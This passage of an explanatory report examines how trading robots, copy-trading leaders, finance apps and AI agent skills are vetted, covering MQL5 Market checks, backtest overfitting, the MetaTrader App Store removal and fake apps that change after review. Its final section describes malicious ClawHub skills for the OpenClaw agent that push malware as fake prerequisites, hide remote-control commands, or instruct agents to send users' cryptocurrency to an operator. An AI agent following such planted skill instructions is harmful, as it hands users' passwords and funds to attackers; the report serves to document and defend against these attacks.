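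SEBI is working on separate rules for AI. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in October 2026 that it was finalising tiered guidelines with accountability standards, data controls, kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). It is also considering a sandbox where firms could test new tools under controlled conditions. Brokers already have to report their AI and machine-learning systems to NSE, though reporting a system does not mean it has been approved. IndiaLaw's *NSE Circular on AI/ML Reporting* (2026) traces this duty to 2019.

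For an agent whose strategy can change, kill switches and human oversight work better than advance approval because they don't depend on knowing the strategy beforehand. An exchange could, for instance, approve an agent for certain stocks, a maximum order size and a maximum daily loss, and require fresh approval only when the company wanted to widen those limits. The broker would still be the principal and have to answer for the agent's orders within those limits.

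## How are trading robots vetted before they are sold?

Traders outside India can buy ready-made robots from online stores, and each store decides what to check. The MQL5 Market is the store inside MetaTrader 4 and MetaTrader 5, two platforms that brokers offer to people who trade currencies and other assets. MetaQuotes makes the platforms and runs the store.

A robot from the Market normally runs on the buyer's own computer and sends its orders to the buyer's broker. MetaQuotes does not handle those orders, so it cannot cap them. It can check the seller and the product, hold the seller's money for a while, and stop selling the product.

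### Sellers need a passport but no licence

MQL5's *Rules of Using the Market Service* require prospective sellers to send a colour photograph of a passport, identity card or driving licence. The check usually takes up to ten working days. The seller's name then appears on a public profile, and nobody may register twice or anonymously. MetaQuotes can cancel a seller's status at any time without giving a reason.

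This makes it harder for a banned seller to return under another name. It also gives a cheated buyer the name of the person to pursue, but the seller may live in another country, and MetaQuotes discloses further personal details only to state authorities.

Sellers do not have to show a licence, a trading record or any qualification. India, by contrast, requires companies that sell secret strategies to register as research analysts.

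### What the product may contain

Every product must be a compiled file, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. Buyers are not allowed to try to turn it back into source code. SEBI would therefore call nearly everything in the store a black box, unless the seller chooses to explain the strategy in full.

The file must not call a DLL, a library of outside code that a Windows program can load. A DLL could let a robot go beyond what MetaTrader's own programming language allows and do almost anything that other programs on the computer can do, such as search for saved passwords. MetaQuotes' *The checks a trading robot must pass before publication in the Market* gives users' safety as the reason for the ban, which also covers functions borrowed from other compiled robots. This is probably the store's best protection against theft, because software can apply it to every file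 without guessing what the seller intends.

Sellers must not make a robot behave differently depending on the account type, account number or broker's server. The rule is presumably meant to stop robots that behave well in testing and badly on a real account. The rule is hard to enforce by testing, because such a robot would behave well throughout the test.

Advertising rules also bar sellers from promising or hinting at profits in a product's name, logo, screenshots or description. Sellers may not use superlatives or pictures of money, or present a backtest as real trading. Buyers will probably still see backtests, since the rule against presenting them as real trading would hardly be necessary if sellers could not show them at all. Read literally, though, the ban on hinting at profits would rule out a screenshot of any profitable backtest.

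MetaQuotes tightened these rules in 2021. From July it banned pop-up advertisements inside products, according to MQL5's *Updates in Rules to improve Market products*, and it later began automatically lowering the ratings of products with poor descriptions. The faults listed in MQL5's *Market Product rating calculation now includes description quality* included too many emojis and links to Telegram, a messaging app. Presentation is easier to check than accuracy, and a seller whose robot loses money can still write a description that avoids these faults.

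### Ten minutes in the tester

Validation starts as soon as the seller uploads the file. Software runs the robot several times with different assets, time frames and trading conditions in the strategy tester, a simulator that replays past prices. This usually takes no more than ten minutes, according to MetaTrader 5's instructions for sellers.

The test mainly checks for programming errors. Before each order, a robot should confirm that the account has enough margin, the money that the broker sets aside as security for the trade. The order's volume must be between the broker's minimum and maximum and a multiple of a fixed step. MetaQuotes suggests that developers try their robots with a $1 deposit to see whether the robots report a shortage of funds or send orders the account can't cover.

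The test also covers stop levels. A stop-loss order closes a losing trade at a set price, and a broker may require a minimum distance between that price and the current one. In one of MetaQuotes' examples, a robot buys euros with dollars when the minimum is 30 points, or $0.0003 per euro. The broker's server rejects a stop 26 points below the current price and accepts one 30 points below. Other errors on the list include dividing by zero and trying to change an order that is about to execute.

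These checks are useful because a robot that doesn't detect that the broker has rejected its stop-loss could hold a falling position with no limit on the loss. Each new version must also pass the test, and buyers install updates by hand, so a seller can't quietly replace the robot on a user's computer.

MetaQuotes calls the test formal and warns that a robot that passes may still not achieve the results in its description, make a profit or run without errors. Elsewhere in its rules, MetaQuotes says the test checks that a product does what the seller states, but a ten-minute automatic run can hardly confirm that for a complicated strategy.

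Buyers can try a robot before they pay, but the demo also runs only in the strategy tester, so the free trial is another backtest. A one-month rental for a small fee or a link to monitored results from a trading account is more informative, but sellers don't have to offer either.

### Moderation by complaint

On 7 September 2018, MetaQuotes announced that moderators would no longer check products by hand before publication because this took too many resources. The announcement appears in a forum thread, *How To Get Approval To Sell Expert Advisers On The Mql5 Community*. Since then, the store has published products as soon as they pass the automatic checks and has relied on users to report those that break the rules. MetaQuotes wrote that it believed this would be as effective as manual moderation, but gave no figures.

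Users can report a picture of banknotes on a product page much more easily than a bad strategy, because they can't read the code and may not know whether to blame a loss on the robot, the settings or the market. Reviews may also be misleading, since new buyers of a risky robot may be delighted with it for months.

Cost does not fully explain the change. By 2021 the store was publishing dozens of new products a day. If it published 40 a day and each took an hour to review, five people working eight-hour shifts could have kept up, though updates would have added to the work. MetaQuotes takes 20% of each sale, and paid products cost at least $30. But an hour is too short to find out whether a strategy makes money. Manual moderators probably spent most of their effort on descriptions, where complaints work reasonably well.

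### A robot that doubles its stake

Suppose a robot bets $1 on whether a price will rise or fall, with an even chance of winning or losing the stake. It doubles the stake after each loss and goes back to $1 after a win, a strategy gamblers call a martingale. If it loses $1, $2 and $4, it is down $7, and winning the next bet of $8 leaves it $1 ahead.

The account holds $1,023, which covers exactly ten bets in a row (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023). A round is a series of bets that ends with either a win or ten straight losses. The owner withdraws the $1 profit after each winning round. The chance of ten straight losses is 1 in 1,024, so the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1,023/1,024)ⁿ.

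| Rounds | Chance that the account survives | Profit if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | $50 |
| 200 | 82% | $200 |
| 710 | 50% | $710 |
| 1,000 | 38% | $1,000 |

The robot makes nothing on average. In each round it has 1,023 chances in 1,024 of winning $1, and one chance in 1,024 of losing $1,023. Trading costs would make the average negative, and a broker's margin requirements could end a round before the tenth bet.

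This robot could pass every formal check. It can confirm that it has enough money before each order, its doubled orders are still multiples of the broker's volume step, and it needs no DLL. The seller can describe it calmly and even accurately. In a backtest of 200 rounds, or about 400 trades, it would have an 82% chance of making a profit in every round. A seller whose backtest included a losing round could start the test on a different date.

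The order sizes would often reveal that a robot doubles its bets after losses. In about three-quarters of the clean 200-round records, the robot would at some point have lost seven bets in a row and staked $128 on the next. An automatic test could flag any robot whose orders grow after losses, which is much easier than judging whether a strategy will make money. The store could report the result in one line on the product page. The checks that MetaQuotes describes to developers don't include such a test.

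### After the sale

MetaQuotes freezes the seller's money for a week after each sale and releases it if it has found no payment violations. The hold seems to be meant to catch problems such as stolen cards, and it is too short to expose a bad robot. A buyer who ran the doubling robot for ten rounds a day would complete 50 rounds in a trading week, and 95% of such buyers would have seen only profits by the time the seller could withdraw the money.

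If MetaQuotes finds fraud or a misleading description, it blocks the seller's account and refunds buyers the price of the robot, but the rules exclude any liability for trading losses. Otherwise buyers cannot return a product. They have a month from purchase to ask the seller to fix a robot that crashes or doesn't do what the description states, and general complaints such as "It does not work" don't count under MQL5's rules. The doubling robot does what its seller designed it to do, so if its description were honest, the buyer would have no grounds for complaint under these rules.

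MetaQuotes can also delist a product indefinitely, without giving a reason or notifying the people who bought it. Delisting stops new sales, but existing buyers can still download the robot and install it on as many computers as their purchase allows (at least five).

There are good reasons to leave bought copies working after a robot is withdrawn. Buyers have paid for them, the seller may have withdrawn the robot only to fix a small error, and a robot that suddenly stopped could leave its owner with open trades that nothing was managing. But copies also keep working when MetaQuotes removes a robot because it is dangerous, and their owners may go on using them without knowing of the danger. It would take MetaQuotes little effort to send them a message.

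The store run by cTrader, a rival trading platform, was stricter about old software. cTrader announced in *The biggest upgrade for sellers* that on 10 January 2026 it would block any bot last updated before 1 July 2025. The change was part of a new system for managing versions and had no obvious connection to safety, but a store that can block outdated bots could presumably block harmful ones too.

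### How much a good backtest is worth

Besides checking robots for programming errors, a store could vet them by their past results. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading strategies that people had developed and backtested on Quantopian, a website for writing trading algorithms. A strong backtest was a poor guide to how a strategy performed afterwards. All four researchers worked for Quantopian, which makes this unflattering result about its users' backtests more credible.

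The main cause is overfitting, in which a developer keeps adjusting a strategy until it fits past prices, including their random movements. Investors often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above a safe rate, divided by how much its returns vary from year to year. By a rough calculation, luck alone moves this ratio up or down by about 1 in a one-year backtest. If a developer tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies this way, the best will typically show a ratio of about 2.5, which would be excellent if it were real. If a store ranked 888 worthless strategies the same way, the top one would show about 3.2.

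Variants of a single strategy resemble one another, so trying 100 of them would inflate the best result less than trying 100 unrelated strategies would. But a store sees only the version the seller uploads. It doesn't know how many the seller tried, so it can't correct for the inflation.

Vetting a robot's data and methods wouldn't reliably show how it will perform either. Guecioueur (2023) studied investors on a platform that gave them price and economic data and machine-learning tools for building strategies. Some investors benefited substantially, but their Sharpe ratios on new data varied widely, even among those who used the same information.

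A better method is to test the robot on prices that didn't exist when the seller wrote it. The store could keep the uploaded file, run it with simulated money for six months and publish the result beside the seller's backtest. This would expose many overfitted robots, as well as any with past price movements stored in the code. It would not reliably identify good ones, because even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, needs about four years of results before its record can be clearly distinguished from luck. The doubling robot would have only a 28% chance of surviving the six months at ten rounds a day (about 1,300 rounds), but a 78% chance at two rounds a day.

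### Copying a trader instead of buying a robot

Copy-trading platforms rely on live records, which seem harder to fake because trades can't be made retroactively. The copied traders, known as leaders, also risk their own money, whereas a robot's seller gets paid whether or not the buyer makes money. Some regulators require a licence to offer copy trading, but leaders may need no qualification.

In *Stranger Danger?* (2024), Kawai, Soska and colleagues collected data from two cryptocurrency copy-trading platforms, TraderWagon and Bybit, between October 2022 and August 2023. Anyone could become a leader, a trader whose trades others copy, on either platform. The average copier on TraderWagon entrusted $1,000 to $2,000 to a portfolio.

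The platforms ranked leaders and capped how many people could copy each one, which limited how many customers one bad trader could hurt. TraderWagon allowed between 50 and 200 copiers for each way of copying a portfolio, depending partly on how much money the portfolio held. Bybit allowed 100 for a new leader and up to 2,000 for those who had deposited enough and made consistent profits. But neither platform tied its cap directly to risk, and a leader who doubled every losing bet would make consistent profits until the account collapsed. Bybit also allowed 2,000 copiers for anyone who entered its trading competition, whatever their level.

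According to *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018), some other platforms gave each trader a risk score based on borrowing, diversification and the volatility of what the trader bought. Such a score would probably catch a trader who borrowed heavily to buy one cryptocurrency. A score based only on average volatility might miss the doubling strategy, because most of that strategy's bets are tiny.

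Leaders on TraderWagon took 10% of their copiers' profits and none of the copiers' losses. If 100 people each put $1,000 behind a leader and the portfolio gains 20%, the copiers make $20,000 and the leader collects $2,000 of that, plus any gain on the leader's own stake. If the portfolio falls 20%, the copiers lose $20,000 and the leader loses only on that stake. A leader with little money in the portfolio therefore has good reason to take big risks.

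The live records were also easy to game. A TraderWagon leader could run six portfolios at once, each with its own record, and could close a losing one and start again. Half the portfolios lasted less than three days. A leader betting on coin flips has about a 3% chance of winning five in a row with one portfolio, and about a 17% chance that at least one of six will. Showing the winning portfolio is like running a hundred backtests and showing the best, except that the trades are real. Kawai and colleagues traced one leader whose fourth portfolio reached TraderWagon's front page in February 2023. Most of the leader's later portfolios soon closed at a loss.

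A platform could prevent much of this by showing one record for each person, including every closed portfolio. Bybit allowed only one portfolio per leader until March 2023, but it then let leaders open subaccounts, and its public data no longer show which portfolios belong to the same person.

### How rankings change what customers do

Copiers mostly followed whichever ranking the platform showed them, even though the rankings predicted future returns poorly. In March 2023 TraderWagon replaced its main front-page list, which ranked portfolios by 30-day return, with several short lists based on different measures. After that, 30-day return explained significantly less of how many copiers a portfolio had. A platform's choice of ranking is therefore a kind of vetting, since it largely determines which traders get other people's money.

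Apesteguia and colleagues tested how rankings affect risk-taking in 176 people at the University of Heidelberg. Each participant chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The riskiest could rise quickly, but in each of 40 periods it had a 4% chance of crashing to half its starting price, so anyone who held it to the end had about an 80% chance of a crash.

In the second round, 80 participants simply chose again. Another 48 first saw a ranking of those 80 participants' first-round earnings. A further 48 saw the same ranking with a button that let them copy someone on it.

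| Group in the second round | Chose the riskiest asset, or copied someone who had |
|---|---|
| No information about others | 26 of 80 (32%) |
| Ranked list | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Ranked list and copy button | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The list alone clearly increased risk-taking. The evidence that the button added to this effect is weaker because it depends on a difference of eight people. More cautious participants were more likely to copy, which is worrying if it holds for real customers, but only 17 people copied anyone. The participants were also students playing for about €12 each.

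A larger trial in Canada had a similar result on copying. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* describes an experiment in which 3,509 people traded made-up stocks with play money. Those who could see and copy a "high performing" trader put 18% more of their trading into the stocks that trader was promoting than a control group did, but they didn't trade more often. People who saw a leaderboard comparing their results with others' made 14% fewer trades than the control group, which surprised the regulator and suggests that rankings don't always encourage people to gamble.

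The Heidelberg copiers had the highest average earnings in the experiment. Twelve of the 17 had copied the top earner from the first round, who had made that money on the riskiest asset. In the second round the top earner switched to a much safer asset and did well. The copiers could not tell from the ranking how much of the first result was luck or what the trader would do next.

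## How do mobile app stores screen and remove financial apps?

Many people trade on MetaTrader entirely by phone, through an app that Apple and Google had to approve. The two companies run the main phone app stores, and they vet a financial app largely by asking who publishes it and whether that publisher holds the right licence. Apple's strongest power over a listed app is to remove it, and in September 2022 it removed MetaTrader for more than five months.

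### Who may publish a financial app

Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, a trading or investing app should come from the financial institution that provides the service, and that institution must hold the necessary licences everywhere it offers the app. Firms in banking, crypto trading and other heavily regulated fields should publish their apps as companies, not as individual developers. Apple allows crypto exchange apps only in countries where the exchange has a licence, but it allows crypto wallets, which store cryptocurrency, from any developer enrolled as an organisation. Apple bans apps for binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price, and suggests that developers build a web app instead.

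One developer posted a rejection notice on the Apple Developer Forums in which Apple demanded documentary evidence of licences everywhere the app was available. Apple also wanted the seller's name in the store to match the exchange's.

Google's *Financial Services* policy requires a declaration form from every app with any financial feature, and it also bans binary options. The policy is most detailed on loans. Google must be able to connect the developer's account to the lender's licence, Indian loan apps must be on a list kept by the central bank, and personal loan apps may not read borrowers' contacts or photos. The policy requires little of stock-trading apps beyond the form and a general duty to obey local law.

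Both companies tightened their rules in late 2025. On 29 October, Google began requiring, in more than 15 jurisdictions including the US and the EU, that crypto exchanges and wallets that hold customers' coins be licensed, ForkLog reported. After an outcry from crypto users, Google clarified that wallets whose users keep their own keys were exempt. Elsewhere, exchanges may keep publishing their apps without showing Google a licence unless it asks, according to The Hacker News' *Google Requires Crypto App Licenses* (2025).

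Apple began requiring licences from crypto exchanges in October 2022, which could delay approval significantly, according to The National Law Review. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* (2025) reports that Apple revised its guidelines again on 13 November 2025. The revision added crypto exchanges to the fields in which a company must publish the app, and it barred loans with a yearly cost above 36%, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*.

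Apple's rules on trading licences don't apply to apps that iPhone owners in the EU and Japan install from other marketplaces. Apple still checks those apps, but licensing is left to the local authorities. Google, by contrast, said that in 2026 it would open its identity checks to all Android developers, including those who distribute apps outside Google Play. Students and hobbyists would be able to distribute apps to a limited number of devices without the full check.

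### Where an AI agent fits

Neither Apple's rules on trading apps nor Google's financial policy mentions automated trading. Suppose a start-up's app has an agent that trades in customers' accounts at an outside broker. The start-up chooses the trades and the broker executes them, so it isn't clear which is the institution "performing such services" under Apple's rules. Depending on how strictly they read the rule, reviewers could reject the app or allow it as a tool. Google's policy is a little clearer. It counts personalised advice as a financial service, so the start-up would probably have to complete the form.

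A general assistant such as Claude is a different case, because the user adds the trading ability after installing the app. Apple makes an app's publisher responsible for the chatbots and plug-ins offered inside it, and requires the user's explicit consent before the app shares data with any one of them. In effect, Apple leaves the vetting of plug-ins to the assistant's maker. It is unclear whether a connector counts as "offered" in the app if the user pasted in its address. Robinhood customers have to finish connecting an outside agent on a desktop computer, so an agent can begin trading without review by a mobile app store.

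### MetaTrader leaves the App Store

MetaTrader connects its users to many brokers. ProPublica reported that MetaQuotes, the app's developer, let the brokers it contracted with sublicense the software to others, with few checks on whether the sublicensees were legitimate. A criminal could therefore set up a sham broker and have victims reach it through the genuine app. The usual method was "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends someone online and persuades them to make larger and larger deposits.

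In September 2022, Forbes described a 52-year-old Californian, whom it called Cy, who lost over $1 million in a scam that used the trading app MetaTrader 5. A stranger named Jessica messaged him in October 2021 and later walked him through installing the app and making practice trades. He put in $10,000, then more. The app showed his $440,000 growing to $2.2 million, then falling to minus $480,000, and he put in another $600,000 to win the money back. All the balances were fake. Cy had assumed the app was legitimate because it was on the App Store, where it had 4.7 stars, so Apple's approval helped the fraudsters.

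Apple told Forbes that it was investigating complaints. ProPublica published its own investigation on 13 September, and ten days later Apple removed MetaTrader 4 and 5. In its letter to MetaQuotes, Apple said only that the apps did not comply with its guidelines (Oladipupo, 2022, *Apple Pulls Down MT4 and MT5 Trading Apps from App Store*). Some people in the industry suspected a link to sanctions on Russia, where MetaQuotes originated, but the company denied this. The timing makes fraud the likelier reason, though Apple never confirmed it. Google kept both apps in its store.

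People who already had the apps could keep using them. Three days after the removal, the broker Admiral Markets told its clients that they would lose access only if they deleted the app, and that they would get no updates in the meantime (*Important Update Regarding MetaTrader Mobile Apps for Apple Users*, 2022). A victim halfway through a fraud like Cy's could therefore still open the app, see invented profits and send more money.

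Apple can block apps from being installed or launched, as well as remove them from its store. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reported that in one month Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store. Blocking MetaTrader on every iPhone would have cut off honest traders, which a warning about sham brokers would have avoided.

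When Apple removed the two MetaTrader apps, honest brokers lost their main way of reaching new iPhone customers. The apps held 83.8% of the market in mid-2022, and dozens of brokers depended on them, according to Finance Magnates' *FX/CFDs Industry Reacts to Apple's MetaTrader Apps Removal*. Admiral Markets directed clients to its own app. On 12 October, 19 days after the removal, MetaQuotes released a new version of MetaTrader 5 that ran in a phone's web browser, so users didn't need an app store, according to investingLive's *Road to the App Store* (2023).

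Scammers adapted too. In *Fool's Gold*, Gallagher described playing along with one gang for the security company Sophos from October 2022. Someone posing as a Hong Kong woman recommended gold trading and sent a link to a fake bank's website, which offered copies of MetaTrader 4 altered to include the gang's server. To install the iPhone version, a victim had to accept a management profile, a file that gives an outside organisation some control over the phone. When Gallagher asked why, the scammer blamed US sanctions.

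Gallagher called the genuine app's absence "a boon to the scammers", because targets had no legitimate copy to download instead. This is only partly convincing, since Cy had the legitimate copy and still lost everything he put in. The extra step probably put some people off, as another Sophos researcher, Jagadeesh Chandraiah, said that many potential victims would sense something wrong if they couldn't download a trading app directly (Sophos, 2023). So the delisting seems to have made iPhone owners harder to cheat, but it also gave the scammers an excuse for the odd installation. Whether total losses fell is unknown.

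### MetaTrader returns

Apple restored MetaTrader 4 and 5 to the App Store on 6 March 2023. MetaQuotes' *MetaTrader 4 and 5 Applications Are Back in the Apple AppStore* (2023) says the company gave Apple "extended explanations surrounding operational technicalities" and that the apps complied fully with Apple's requirements. It mentions no change to the apps or to how MetaQuotes licensed brokers. Apple never publicly explained the suspension, according to FinanceFeeds' *MetaTrader 4 and MetaTrader 5 reinstated to Apple Store*.

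MetaQuotes may well have become more careful. Oladipupo reported that it was demanding more from new brokers that wanted to use the software under another firm's licence, but that began before Apple removed the app. Nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the app was any safer when it returned, and other trading platforms could not learn from the case what Apple expected of them.

Part of the difficulty was that Apple could remove only the whole MetaTrader app, although the fault lay with some of the brokers that users could reach through it. MetaQuotes was better placed to act against individual brokers because it decided who could use its software. India's National Stock Exchange can similarly shut off a single algorithm with its kill switch. If a dangerous connector appeared in an AI assistant, Apple would again have to either remove an app with millions of honest users or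 press its maker to act.

### Apps that changed after approval

Some gangs got their own apps into the stores by disguising them. In February 2023 Sophos reported the first two such apps known to have passed Apple's review. One, Ace Pro, posed as a QR code scanner. Sophos believes that the app connected to a website with harmless scanning code during the review, and that the scammers redirected it after approval to a server that delivered a fake trading screen. Money that victims "deposited" went to the gang. The other app, MBM_BitScan, was also on Google Play under the name BitScan. Apple and Google removed the apps after Sophos reported them.

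Sophos' *Scammers Also Snuck 7 New Fake Apps* (2023) describes seven more that had turned up by August. One of them, BerryX, was supposedly about reading. Many of the seven reused the same templates and descriptions, so Sophos suspected that only one or two gangs were behind them. This reflects poorly on the stores, because near-copies of a known scam should be among the easier things to find. Apple now uses AI to compare apps with one another.

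In October 2024, Group-IB, another security company, published its findings on fake trading apps in both stores. One of the apps, SBI-INT, claimed to calculate algebraic formulas and the volumes of solids. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Trading Apps* (2024), its code apparently checked the date and showed the mathematics only before 22 July 2024, so the app could stop showing it without any change on a server. The app was gone from Apple's store a few weeks after it was published there, and the gang began spreading it through phishing websites for both iPhones and Android phones.

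Google defends against that second route with Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner. In 2025 it blocked 266 million risky installations of apps that came from a browser or messaging service and asked for sensitive permissions. A fake trading app that only displays invented balances may not need any of those permissions, so it could get through.

These cases have a common cause. An app's behaviour depends on the file the developer submits, the date, the user's account and what a server sends back, and a reviewer sees one combination of these on one day. Every test of SBI-INT on 1 July would have shown only formulas, so a more thorough check at submission would not have helped unless someone read the code and noticed the date. A check on an ordinary user's phone in August would have found the fraud quickly.

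Apple bans hidden features and forbids apps to download code that changes what they do. These rules give Apple grounds to expel a developer, but they don't make such changes easier to detect, especially when a fake trading screen is a web page displayed inside the app. Google rechecks apps after publication. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had posed as games or utilities and then changed in order to commit financial fraud.

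The licensing rules missed these apps simply because a gang that disguises its trading app as a calculator never has to show a trading licence. The paperwork therefore falls mainly on firms that admit what their apps do. The rules still have some value, since a victim may wonder why a trading platform is listed as a QR scanner. But most users trust what they find in the store, and *Apple Hit With Class Action Suit Over Alleged Scam Crypto Apps* (Gocher, 2025) reports a proposed lawsuit that accuses Apple of betraying that trust.

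An honest AI agent can also change after a store approves it, because its maker can usually replace the model or instructions on a server without submitting a new version of the app.

### What the stores count

Apple and Google publish large numbers every year about the apps and developers they turn away.

| Year | Submissions Apple rejected | Developer accounts Apple ended | Apps Google blocked | Developer accounts Google banned |
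|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nearly 1.7 million | 428,000 | | |
| 2023 | | | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | | | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | Over 2 million | 193,000 | Over 1.75 million | Over 80,000 |

An earlier Apple announcement gives the 2022 figures, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps* gives Google's figures for 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Apple rejected a little over a fifth of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed.

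Most of those rejections were unrelated to theft. Apple turned down over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 371,000 for being spam, copies or misleading. Hidden or undocumented features, the category closest to the SBI-INT trick, accounted for about 22,000, or roughly 1%. Apple counts submissions rather than apps, so a developer who submits the same broken app five times can add five to the total.

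Apple's best-known figure, the $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions it prevented in 2025, covers payment and credit card fraud, as does its count of 5.4 million stolen cards. The figure does not measure how much of people's savings Apple kept out of fake investment apps. Cy's losses would not have been counted, because he sent his money through a crypto exchange.

Even a rejection count limited to scam apps would be hard to interpret. Suppose gangs submit 1,000 fake trading apps one year and a store rejects 900. The next year they submit 5,000 and it rejects 4,500. Rejections have risen fivefold, but so has the number of scams that got through, from 100 to 500.

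A falling count is just as ambiguous. Google blocked about a quarter fewer apps in 2025 than in 2024. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google credits its AI-powered protections with deterring people from trying. That may be true, but the number would also fall if more bad apps were getting past the checks. Apple rejected more submissions but closed fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2022. It says AI development tools are driving a surge in submissions, which could raise rejections without any change in the amount of fraud.

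Better evidence would look at how apps affect users, as researchers do when they measure how often unwanted apps reach phones from each source. Apple's announcement that it removed 59,000 apps for changing after approval doesn't include how many people installed them, how long each one stayed in the store after it changed, or how much money its users lost.

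## What happened when an agent marketplace opened without review?

ClawHub, the public store of skills for OpenClaw, opened with almost none of the checks that Apple, Google or MetaQuotes apply. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, and it became very popular in early 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone could publish a skill with a text file and an account more than a week old. By 1 February, about one listing in eight was malicious.

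### A text file with the user's own access

When a skill's description fits the task, the agent loads the skill's instructions and follows them. It can then run commands, read files and use accounts the user is signed in to.

Robinhood's limits on its connector don't help if a skill leads the user or the agent to install a password stealer, because the thief can then try to log in to the broker as the customer. Two-factor authentication might stop the thief, but the dedicated account would not.

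ClawHub could not simply ban skills that need powerful access. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of about 64,000 skills for signs of sensitive abilities, such as reading files or handling passwords. They found at least one sign in 85% of the skills, and signs of running commands in 58%. The search was crude, since it counted a web address as a sign of network access. Even so, a ban on running commands would probably remove more than half of ClawHub's skills, whereas MetaQuotes can ban outside code libraries and keep its store running.

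### The Koi audit

Researchers at OpenSourceMalware found at least 14 malicious skills uploaded to ClawHub between 27 and 29 January, all posing as crypto trading or wallet tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. The security company Koi (2026) then examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious, about 12%. It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

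About half of the campaign's skills targeted people with cryptocurrency. They posed as wallet trackers, fee monitors and bots for Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. Others posed as tools for summarising YouTube videos or updating software, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's.

Nearly all the campaign's skills had a professional-looking page that told the user to install another program first, and that program was malware. The skill itself could therefore contain little more than text and a link. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

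Koi also found two Polymarket skills containing a hidden command that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Both appeared to search the market as promised, so a user who tried them out would have seen a working product.

The attack was easy to mount. By 5 February Antiy, another security company, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above genuine ones. A limit of ten skills per new account would have held those twelve accounts to 120. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but would have had to wait a week before using them.

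Manual review of ClawHub still seems to have been feasible when Koi argued that it can't keep up once a store has more than 2,000 skills. At ten minutes each, one person could have read all 2,857 skills in twelve weeks, and near-identical copies would have gone faster. Review became much harder soon afterwards. Xiong and Zhang found that 26,229 of the skills visible in June dated from March, or about 850 a day. Keeping up at the same pace would have taken 18 people working eight-hour days.

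### Why the counts differ

Other researchers got very different results. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found far fewer malicious skills in a store of nearly the same size. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenClaw's foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published the results of ClawHub's own automatic review in *ClawHub Security Signals*. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count by Liu and colleagues that covered several public stores.

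| Count | Date (2026) | Malicious | Examined | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | Early in the year | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% | Judged "likely malicious" against a list of security risks |
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 12% | Researcher checked each finding |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | Under 8% | Running total as the store grew |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% | Verdict of ClawHub's automatic review |
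| Liu and colleagues, in *SKILLLITE* | By June | 157 | 98,380 | 0.2% | Confirmed by the skill's behaviour |

Timing probably explains part of the gap between *ClawdPwned* and Koi. The store had 301 fewer skills when *ClawdPwned* examined it, which suggests a slightly earlier date. A gang can upload hundreds of skills in a few days. Koi's method also suited this campaign, because anyone who recognises one copy of a repeated trick can find the rest.

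Every total depends on how copies are counted. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, lists 76 cases that its researchers confirmed by hand. They counted a skill again if it reappeared under another name or author, and they didn't have time to check everything their software flagged.

Researchers also disagree about what "malicious" means. ClawHub applies the label to a browser skill that openly promotes getting past websites' bot checks. The skill may harm websites, but not necessarily the person who installs it. Liu and colleagues required evidence of harmful behaviour, a stricter test that would miss a skill whose harm never appeared while they were watching.

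The often-repeated figure of 20% looks doubtful. *SkillGate* (2026) pairs it with Antiy's count of 1,184 skills, while *SKILLITE*, citing Cisco, pairs it with a count of just over 800. For 20% to be right, the store would have needed about 5,900 skills in the first case and 4,000 in the second. But Koi's count reached 824 only after the store had passed 10,700 skills.

### Stolen money

There appears to be no publicly verified case of someone losing money to a malicious ClawHub skill. Koi found that the campaign's Mac malware could copy saved passwords and data from more than 60 kinds of crypto wallet, but Koi didn't name any victims or say how much money was lost, if any.

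Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's software, reported the closest thing to a documented loss. It found a skill that instructed agents to send cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet to buy a new token jointly. The operator bought tokens at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 described agents pooling their money this way but did not report how many took part or how much they sent.

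Thefts could easily have happened without anyone linking them to ClawHub. A user whose wallet was emptied in March might not suspect a video summariser installed in February. Blockchain records show where the coins went but not how the thief got the key. OpenClaw promises in *Security* to publicly disclose any ClawHub flaw that has affected users, including one that let malicious content through, but someone has to find the affected users first.

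Download figures don't show how many people were harmed. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. Attackers can inflate that number, and researchers add to it when they download skills to audit a store. A skill that relies on a fake prerequisite also does no harm until someone installs the prerequisite. The number of victims could be a small fraction of the number of downloads, although each victim could lose everything in their wallet.

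### What OpenClaw added

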